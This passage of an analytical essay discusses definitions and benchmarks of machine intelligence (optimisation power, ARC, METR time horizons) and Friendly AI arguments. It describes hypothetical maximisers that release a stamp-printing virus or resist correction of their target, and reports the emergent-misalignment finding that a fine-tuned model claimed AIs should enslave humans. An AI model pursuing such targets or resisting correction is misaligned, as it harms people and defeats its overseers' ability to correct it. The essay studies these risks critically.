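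Measuring intelligence by efficiency also conflicts with how people ordinarily use the word. If a data centre reasons like a ten-year-old and a phone reasons like a nine-year-old on a thousandth of the computing power, most people would call the data centre more intelligent, even though the phone is far more efficient.

### Wealth and authority

The economist Robin Hanson asked what separates optimisation power from wealth and power. Another commenter answered that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence, as when somebody buys a phone instead of designing one. This explains where the improbable result came from, but the result still counts towards the buyer's score.

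Patel (2026) describes the same problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and somebody pointed out that this would make the world's most powerful politicians the most intelligent people. By that definition, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make other people cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

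Counting resources deals with part of this. If we treat the Soviet state as one of Stalin's resources, we can ask what he would have achieved with a clerk's salary and no police. But taking control of that state was itself an unlikely achievement. Somebody has to choose when the count starts, because the state is one of his resources if it starts in 1940 but part of what he achieved if it starts in 1900.

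A reader replied to Patel that an AI could run thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals, so it wouldn't depend on people's cooperation the way a politician does. That may be true, but it raises the same accounting question, because the computers that run the copies are also resources.

### Which resources

Hanson thought that dividing by "resources" made little sense and proposed a *production function*, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. The function shows how much the output changes when a single input increases. Yudkowsky replied that this still divides extra output by extra input. That reply is inadequate because a production function can represent diminishing returns, which a single ratio can't, though his other objections are stronger.

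A production function works best for things that come in interchangeable units, like steel. Information mostly doesn't come in such units, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, it is unclear what quantity of resources she has used. Economists can compare unlike things by their market prices, but as Yudkowsky remarked, "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations", because somebody in the market has to work out the values first.

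Looking inside the system doesn't settle how to weigh one resource against another either. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, pointed out that a well-organised AI would divide its computing power among its tasks so that moving some from one task to another wouldn't help. If such an AI will give up two units of processing for one of memory, a unit of memory is worth twice as much to it as a unit of processing. But an observer who doesn't already know that the AI is well organised can't tell whether memory is that valuable or the AI is bad at using processors.

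The choice of resource can reverse a ranking. Deep Blue and Kasparov had the same time on the clock, and Deep Blue won, so it was the better player per hour. Kasparov was far better per unit of energy, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and better still per position examined, since Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second. Data is harder to count, because Kasparov had decades of practice, while Deep Blue had chess knowledge built in by its engineers and their grandmaster advisers.

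### Bostrom's different usage

Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" for effort in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom defines optimisation power as the effort put into making a system more intelligent, whether by people or by the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. His optimisation power is therefore an input to a project, unlike Yudkowsky's, which is an effect on the world.

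The reading guide treats the equation as true by definition, so nobody can use the equation to predict anything without a separate estimate of recalcitrance. Effort alone can be a poor predictor of progress. For example, the guide finds surprisingly little relationship between funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, and several indicators of progress in the technology.

The equation also needs a scale for intelligence. A commenter asked whether doubling a computer's speed doubles its intelligence, because it calculates twice as many square roots, or adds a fixed amount, because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. If speed doubles every year, intelligence grows exponentially on the first scale and linearly on the second. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, points out in Bostrom's defence that Bostrom called his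 equations "intended for illustration only" and acknowledged that a single dimension was a simplification.

### Skill and how a system acquired it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts experience and prior knowledge as resources, which Yudkowsky's discussion mostly leaves aside. He counts them because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough of either. People once took chess as a sign of general intelligence because nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong human player must have learned. Deep Blue reached the same skill through its engineers' work, and in Chollet's view the intelligence was theirs. He uses this to explain the *AI effect*, the habit of denying that a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it.

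He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving aside the weights for how valuable each skill is, a task contributes

GD / (P + E)

to the score, which averages over tasks and over possible courses of training. *ARCLE* (2024), which turns Chollet's puzzles into a training environment, explains the terms. GD is *generalisation difficulty*, P is prior knowledge and E is experience. Chollet defines all three by the lengths of shortest programs, as shares of the length of the solution. GD is the share that the simplest rule fitting the training examples leaves out.

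Suppose a greenhouse controller needs a 100-bit rule, and 20 of those bits deal with frost. The training nights are all mild, so GD is 0.2. If the controller has the 20 frost bits built in and learns the other 80 from experience, P is 0.2, E is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. If it forgets those 80 bits and has to relearn them, E doubles to 1.6 and the score falls to 0.11.

Built-in knowledge and experience count equally, so a controller with all 100 bits built in also scores 0.2. Its score differs from the learner's only on other tasks, where it never reaches the required skill and scores zero. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The formula also ignores computing time, although Chollet mentions time, energy and risk as possible additions. As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the score exactly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that anyone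 can measure generalisation at all.

### Why Chollet keeps people as the reference

Legg and Hutter tried to rank all agents on one scale without reference to people. Chollet rejects this aim, citing the *no free lunch* theorems, which show that any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A system can be general only over some range of problems, and the human range is narrower than it seems. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

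The theorems weight all problems equally, so they don't refute universal intelligence, which weights some problems more than others. But those weights depend on the reference machine, so somebody still has to choose the range of problems. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people, because he thinks this is the only range anyone can currently assess.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid measuring intelligence against people. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he imagines the Wright brothers designing an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test, standardised on the average pigeon and including measures of wingspan, when they needed a way to calculate lift. This is a good objection to defining intelligence by a human test. It is weaker as advice on measurement, because engineers can measure lift without comparing an aeroplane to a pigeon, while Yudkowsky admits that nobody can measure optimisation power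 on a real-world problem.

Chollet compromises by holding the human element fixed and stating it openly. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), presents a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The test is meant to require no prior knowledge beyond *core knowledge*, which psychologists believe people have from birth or acquire very early: that objects persist, that some things act for a purpose, and the basics of number and geometry. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, points out that puzzles in English would disadvantage anyone who didn't know English.

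ARC gives every test-taker the same few examples and compares the results, without calculating Chollet's formula. The shared examples control for experience within a puzzle, but a system may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand. Core knowledge also reintroduces some human psychology, since it includes the tendency to see purposes in moving shapes.

### Tests in use

The first version of ARC no longer separates the best systems. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that this model, made by the AI company Anthropic, scored 97.5%. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether such scores reflect the ability the test was meant to measure, by checking whether a system that has solved a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones.

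ARC-AGI-3 puts the test-taker in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at the benchmark's release in March 2026 was about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. So even when the tasks and the human standard are agreed, the score depends on how much outside help counts as part of the system.

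METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the probability that the model completes a task which takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model completes 23% of four-hour tasks and 80% of tasks about 12 minutes long.

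A time horizon is measured by how long a person takes on a task, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish in minutes or use an enormous amount of computing. That time also depends on who does the task. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026).

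*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten categories, such as working memory, visual processing and speed, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Separate category scores make that gap visible, whereas a single average would have hidden it. The equal weights are a convention, though, and a system too slow to earn any points for speed but perfect in every other category would still score 90%.

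Epoch AI, a research organisation, fits its Capabilities Index to the scores of AI models alone. Its method comes from educational testing. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known results, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test. As with utilities, the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so we can compare only the gaps between scores. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Epoch AI (September 2026) scores that model at 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5.

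| Test | What people supply | When it stops separating systems |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Core knowledge, and proof that the tasks are solvable | When systems solve every environment |
| METR's time horizon | The time each task takes | When tasks become too long or too few to time reliably |
| *A Definition of AGI* | The categories and the standard | When systems match an educated adult throughout |
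| Epoch's index | Only the choice of benchmarks | When systems score near 100% on all of them |

### What impresses people

Human units are easy to understand and use. An employer who learns that a model can usually handle programming tasks that take a person half a day can plan around that, but can do little with a gain of five points on Epoch's index. When a person has completed a task, we also know that a model's failure doesn't mean the task is impossible.

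The disadvantage is that human effort is a complicated quantity. *Measuring Optimization Power* warns that measuring how impressive a solution is to people involves saying a lot about people, including how they narrow down a search. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, which has to search for good moves afresh in every game, whereas its programmers did their work once. When people can see an obvious program that solves many problems, they count all the solutions together as no more impressive than writing the program. A thousand won games can therefore count as a thousand feats of optimisation if we measure Deep Blue's effort, or as one feat of engineering if we measure its programmers' effort.

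The human working time for a task also depends on which programs people have already written. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers on paper takes about a million single-digit multiplications, or nearly twelve days at one a second. With a computer it takes a moment, so the human time can fall by a factor of a million without the task changing.

In a reply to a commenter, Yudkowsky took this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If problems that a known program can solve take no optimisation, then playing checkers had stopped requiring any, because a program had recently been shown to play it perfectly. Another reader objected that producing a solution can take optimisation even when the solution is already known. This was consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he wanted a measure that wouldn't change whenever somebody wrote a better program.

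Psychometric categories have an even narrower basis, because psychologists find them by looking at how test results vary from person to person. An ability that everyone shares equally won't show up, and neither will one that nobody has. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he asked Hanson how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund. The market value of IQ is evidence only about differences among humans.

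## What the definition did for the design of Friendly AI

Friendly AI researchers wanted a definition of power that didn't rely on human psychology because they were trying to design a machine. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2001 he treated Friendliness as a precaution. He argued that designers should prefer an AI they knew to be friendly over one they were unsure about, but he didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. Once he thought of AIs as optimisation processes, he was sure that a superintelligence could do this.

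### Steering is enough

His argument starts from the premise that a powerful enough AI can do harm whether or not it is really intelligent. *Optimization* also claims, conversely, that an AI with only a weak ability to steer can neither harm nor benefit humanity much.

The converse is less certain. If power means the score in bits, an AI that controls a switch between saving and destroying the world needs only one bit to decide the outcome. Harm also takes less precision than benefit. The essay opens with Richard Dawkins's remark that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive, so a large random change to the world is far more likely to kill people than to help them. A weak optimiser that controls dangerous equipment could therefore do great damage. The claim works better for benefit, since rearranging bricks at random is very unlikely to produce a hospital.

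### Why power does not imply kindness

Because the ordering of outcomes is a separate input, the greenhouse controller with crossed wires steers as strongly as the correctly wired one. Yudkowsky came to picture a powerful AI in the same way. It takes in information, uses a model to link actions to outcomes and a utility function to rank those outcomes, and sends out instructions. Replacing only the utility function would produce a machine that steered just as well toward different outcomes.

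He then looked back at an AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. As far as the design made sense at all, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

People tend to expect an intelligent machine to behave well. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) attributes this partly to the word "intelligence". Studies find that laypeople associate intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and think intelligent people are less likely to be dishonest. In China, the idea also includes modesty. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this correlation comes from features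 of human minds and societies that a machine need not share.

"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" uses "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligence" to avoid suggesting a humanlike mind. If such a machine has the goal of making paperclips, its power is no reason to expect it to be honest, decide that it has enough, or give way to a moral argument.

The argument shows only that power by itself is no evidence of kindness. The definition allows any preference ordering to go with any amount of power, but it doesn't show that all combinations are equally easy to build. Perhaps the only practical way to train a very capable machine also gives it some concern for people. Finding out would require studying how capable machines get their goals, which the definition leaves out.

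Machines with different targets may still need the same things to reach them. *Optimization* describes finding alien machinery in space whose cables are flexible, high-temperature superconductors that carry large currents. An engineer could see that the cables were a superb way to move electricity without knowing what the aliens used it for. Electricity, computers and raw materials are useful for most targets, so a machine could compete with people for them without feeling anything about people.

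### The stamp-collecting device

Nick Hay, then a writer on AI and later a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a machine simple enough for readers to check the argument against a complete design. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography page *Nick J. Hay, M.S* reprints his description. A stamp collector builds a device that runs for one year, can send and receive messages over the internet, and contains an accurate model of the world. For every possible sequence of messages, the device uses the model to predict how many stamps the collector would have at the end of the year. It then sends the sequence that gives the highest count.

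Suppose that an order to a dealer would bring in 500 stamps, spending the collector's savings would bring in 170,000, and a virus that makes the world's printers print stamps would bring in billions. The device sends the virus. According to Hay, the procedure has no step at which the device could realise that the collector didn't mean this, or be satisfied with 170,000 stamps. The model may well predict the collector's horror in full detail, but that horror doesn't change the number of stamps the virus would bring in.

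*The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) uses a similar story about a robot to reject the view that the device really cares about a number inside itself. Offered a choice between one real stamp and adding ten to its internal stamp counter, the robot takes the stamp. It uses its model to predict how many stamps each action will lead to, and tampering with the counter leads to none. AIXI would behave differently, since its goal is a high reward signal, however it gets one. What a machine steers towards therefore depends on exactly what it is designed to compare when it chooses between actions.

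Nobody could build Hay's device as described. A single 1,000-bit message has about 10³⁰¹ possible forms, so a real machine would have to search selectively, and its shortcuts might affect what it did. The example is still a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine must develop common sense as it becomes more powerful. It is weaker evidence about machines whose designs nobody fully understands, because Hay gets answers by reading the design.

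### Choosing the target

If power comes without a direction, somebody has to supply one. Muehlhauser and Helm compare the task to dealing with a genie who gives you fifty years to write down a consistent set of moral principles and will then enforce them throughout the universe for ever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told. It has enormous power and takes its instructions literally. They run several familiar moral ideas through this test:

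| Target | What a machine superoptimizer might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill space with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people to want only to lie on the ground |
| Never harm humans | Exploit any vagueness in "harm" and "human" |
| Follow principles learned from examples | Apply a principle that fitted the examples by accident |

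More precise definitions don't necessarily help. Neuroscientists report that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine given this definition of pleasure could apply the maximum gloss to whatever people feel while lying still. For the last row, Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a well-known story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well at first, even on pictures not used in training, but failed on new photographs of the same forest. Somebody noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had apparently learned to recognise shadows.

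They concede they can't show that every moral theory fails, and they invite readers to try others. Their examples are also guesses about what such a machine would do. But they base these guesses on a sound rule, which is to look for the easiest way to meet the stated target instead of the way its author intended.

Bill Hibbard had proposed that an AI should learn to recognise human happiness and act to increase it in the long run. In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that this assumes a superintelligent mind that is worse than ordinary people at telling a human from a drawing. This objection holds if the machine makes the smiley faces by mistake, but the machine may be able to tell humans from drawings and still have a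 target that both satisfy. To make use of that ability, designers would have to connect the target to the right one of the machine's concepts, and Yudkowsky's example illustrates this difficulty.

### Keeping the target fixed

A machine that improves itself will rewrite its own program many times, so its designers also need its target to stay the same through the rewrites. A maximiser tends to keep its target because it uses that target to evaluate changes to its program. For example, suppose Hay's device could rewrite itself to collect coins. If it predicts a billion stamps with its present program and 1,000 with the new one, it will reject the change.

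Not every self-improving system works like this. Yudkowsky's counterexample is directed evolution, which keeps whatever variants do well on a test and may lose the original aim. He wanted designs that provably keep an "abstract invariant", a fixed description of what the machine is for. He thought this was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was choosing an invariant that wouldn't lead the machine to wipe out humanity.

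Hibbard objected that such a proof would have to take place in a formal mathematical system, and Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of this kind strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Hibbard also cited Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than people. Gödel's theorem is not in itself an obstacle, because it doesn't make any particular fact about a particular program unprovable, and designers can choose a program that suits the proof. Most logicians also reject Penrose's argument. But in 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related and more serious problem, which showed that "relatively straightforward" had been too optimistic. By a theorem of Martin Löb, a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that accepts a successor only after proving it safe therefore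 can't simply rely on the successor's own proofs if both use the same system.

A target can also lose its meaning when the machine's picture of the world changes. Roko, a commenter on *Optimization*, pointed out that a carmaker can describe everything that matters about a finished car in advance, while people who start a runaway process of self-improvement lack the concepts to describe its result. Yudkowsky replied that people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes are steering towards the same result as ancient candle-makers, using parts of nature that the candle-makers never suspected. This is a good reply when only the means are new, but he accepted that it doesn't cover cases in which the goal itself needs restating in new concepts.

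If the designers succeed in building a machine that protects its target, but have chosen the wrong target, the machine will resist their attempts to correct it. Yudkowsky wrote that he noticed this danger early and looked for a target that people could correct and that would stay correctable as the machine rewrote itself.

### Optimisers that are not sentient

The definition leaves out experience, so designers can aim for a powerful optimiser that isn't sentient. Yudkowsky proposed this in December 2008. *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers* summarises two aims. The first is to prevent a machine's models of people from being people, since a machine that predicts somebody in enough detail might create a conscious mind and trap it inside the model. The second is to keep the machine itself from being a person, which would avoid many ethical problems.

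His main reason for the second aim was that "you can't unbirth a child". He imagined a sentient AI that creates trillions of others, all of them distinct people. They are peaceful and pay their way, but they care most about making giant cheesecakes. If they asked for the vote, humanity would have to deny rights to people or let them use most of the galaxy for cheesecake. Designers can always make a nonsentient machine sentient later, but they can't decently undo the creation of a sentient one.

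Designers would need a test for whether a program is a person, and nobody has one. A commenter suspected that the concept of sentience might be incoherent, so that testing for its absence would be like testing for the absence of fairies. The test could at least be one-sided, rejecting many harmless programs as long as it never passed a conscious one.

Muehlhauser and Helm write that a machine superoptimizer need not be sentient, provided that it is very good at achieving its goals. This is right as a point about the definition, which omits sentience. But the definition can't show that engineers could build such a powerful machine without sentience, because that depends on what produces consciousness.

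### Human minds return in the target

The 2004 proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, doesn't attribute a mind to the machine, but it does derive the machine's target from human minds. Yudkowsky had rejected the alternative of using a short list of moral principles. He imagined human drives as the components of a utility function, from U₁ to U₂₄₅. A list of ten commandments might roughly capture the first ten, but the machine would ignore the other 235 and might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Such lists seem adequate only because human listeners already share those other drives.

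Yudkowsky's alternative starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should consider what he would choose if he knew this. Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone alive and to much larger changes than learning one fact. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed.

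To do this, the machine would build a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the task required. In principle it would give the modelled person new knowledge and a year to think, or fifty years to grow up, then see what they wanted. Yudkowsky wrote that the process "passes through, and extrapolates, the human psychology of decision-making".

This doesn't contradict the definition, which always took the ordering as an input. Designers have to consider human psychology when they choose a target for people's benefit, even though they can describe how strongly a machine steers without mentioning it. A commenter on *Optimization* had reached the same view. He had hoped an AI could discover human values by looking for a simple utility function behind the observed facts, but came to think it would need some human guidance on where to start.

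Examining people's minds doesn't make the task easy. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Few noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One praised a woman's smile although he had picked a solemn face.

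Human preferences can also be inconsistent, in which case there is no ordering to copy. Another commenter on *Optimization* described a man who wants security until it bores him, then adventure, then security again. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the brain may contain several systems for assigning value, and that the one that plans ahead may be more consistent than the person's overall behaviour. An AI could then take its utility function from that system and treat the influence of the others as error. They justify this by supposing that people would endorse the planning system's values if they understood their own brains. That may be true, but it is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't get such assumptions from behaviour alone.

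Modelling minds in detail also conflicts with the wish to avoid sentient models. Yudkowsky hoped that predictions about humanity as a whole would need less detail. For example, the machine might be 99% sure that 78% to 82% of people would agree on some proposal, without knowing what any one of them would say. But he worried that a ban on sentient models could bias the results or block some questions, including the question of which models are sentient.

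Hibbard raised three further difficulties:

- People's extrapolated wishes might never agree. Yudkowsky accepted this and wanted the machine to shut down safely if it happened. Hibbard replied that a safe shutdown would do nothing to stop other groups from building dangerous AIs, and that Yudkowsky's advice to stay out of politics made this worse.
- The machine has to be very capable before it can work out what humanity wants, so something else has to guide its development until then. Hibbard expected this to involve learning from rewards, as in the human brain, and wanted to know what the rewards would be.
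- Predicting the consequences of one's values is part of intelligence in general, so it shouldn't appear as a special feature of a theory of friendliness.

The second objection is the most serious. Yudkowsky proposed years of programming and testing before the machine took on the full task, but he didn't say in the essay what target it would have in the meantime. The third objection is partly right, because any capable planner makes predictions. But predicting what will happen is different from asking what Fred would want if he knew more, since Fred may never learn more.

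### Minds that do not maximise

Roko, another critic, denied that his own mind was an optimisation process of Yudkowsky's kind. When a commenter asked him for an example of a mind that doesn't maximise utility, he described a universe with two states, A and B, and a program that alternates between them for ever. The program can't be maximising the value of the state it is in, because if one state were better, it would stay there.

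Shane replied that it perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to alternating and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if utility can depend on whole histories, every possible agent maximises something, so the claim is trivial. Another commenter defended using histories because nobody values a single instant, and pleasure, for example, takes time. A theory of value does need histories, but calling something a utility maximiser then excludes nothing unless the theory also limits which utility functions are allowed.

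Roko also saw no evidence that minds that rewrite themselves tend to become maximisers. If they don't, designers can choose whether to build one, and he thought it dangerous to commit to a maximiser just because the mathematics is simple, since human values might not fit. Yudkowsky agreed that some of the hardest problems in Friendly AI, such as preserving people's self-determination, are difficult to express as maximising expected utility.

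These objections are strong against the plan to build a maximiser with one fixed target, but weaker against the earlier steps of the argument. A machine that steers powerfully but inconsistently can still do enormous harm, and its power is no evidence that it is kind.

### Whether the label assumes its conclusion

Some LessWrong readers complained that the phrase "really powerful optimisation process" assumes the claim it ought to support. One of them imagined a debate over whether the Moon is made of Gouda, in which somebody proposes, for clarity, to call the Moon the "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball". Anyone who accepts that name concedes the debate, even though the name adds no new argument.

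A defender replied that naming a category doesn't imply that anything belongs to it. If "intelligence" makes people picture a human mind, "powerful artificial intelligence" carries more assumptions than the new phrase. This is a fair defence of using the phrase to name a category, but not of applying it to all future AIs.

Another critic argued that people moved from one kind of optimising program to another without noticing. The first kind optimises something inside a computer. For example, a program that designs aircraft wings may run a simulator thousands of times and keep the wing that performs best. The second kind, an AI that optimises real wings, needs much more, including a model of the world and a target that refers to things outside the machine. The critic thought such targets were enormously hard to define.

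The same critic pointed out that an intelligent system might aim to change as little as possible, in which case a cleverer version would change the world less than a stupid one. If the system's goal is for everything to turn out as it would have without the system, the baseline already contains the best possible outcome, so the usual measures give even a perfect performance a score of zero. Such an AI could be very capable without being a powerful optimisation process in the sense that worried Yudkowsky.

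### Systems trained on human text

Designers in 2004 expected to write a target into the machine. Developers of language models instead train a network to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it further to give answers that people approve of and to complete tasks. The resulting system has no obvious part that an engineer could replace with another utility function.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which doesn't require a humanlike mind. They argue that developers can't give an AI system the goal they want, even if they know what it is, because they grow the system instead of designing each part. They also argue that a system doesn't become humanlike by learning to predict people, just as an actor doesn't get drunk by learning to imitate drunks.

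Some evidence suggests that human characters matter more than this comparison implies. In *Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects and claimed that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

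Thinking of the model as an optimisation process gives little reason to expect the experiment's result. The result is less surprising if one asks what sort of person would secretly hand over dangerous code, and what else that person might say. Some psychological vocabulary may therefore help predict the behaviour of systems trained on human writing. But the experiment doesn't suggest that such systems will reliably be kind, because a small amount of extra training changed what a capable model seemed to favour.

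It is also unclear how far these systems have stable targets. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, and their choices fitted a single utility function better. This is only weak evidence that the models are optimisers, because a model may state a preference for an outcome and do nothing to bring it about. When Everitt and his colleagues gave models explicit goals, most of the models didn't fully use their abilities to pursue them.

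In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied the mistakes AI models make. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong target should make the same kind of mistake every time, whereas a confused one should make different mistakes on different attempts. They found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. Larger models were more consistent in some tests and less consistent in others.

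This counts against picturing those models as single-minded maximisers. But a model can become more reliable overall while a larger share of its remaining errors is random. METR's measurements from 2026 show models completing much longer tasks than their predecessors, which they could hardly do without correcting course along the way. None of these results shows what a model would steer towards if it had far more power. Hay could answer that question for his device by reading four lines of its design, but the developers of a language model have to infer the answer from its behaviour and from what they can find inside the network.
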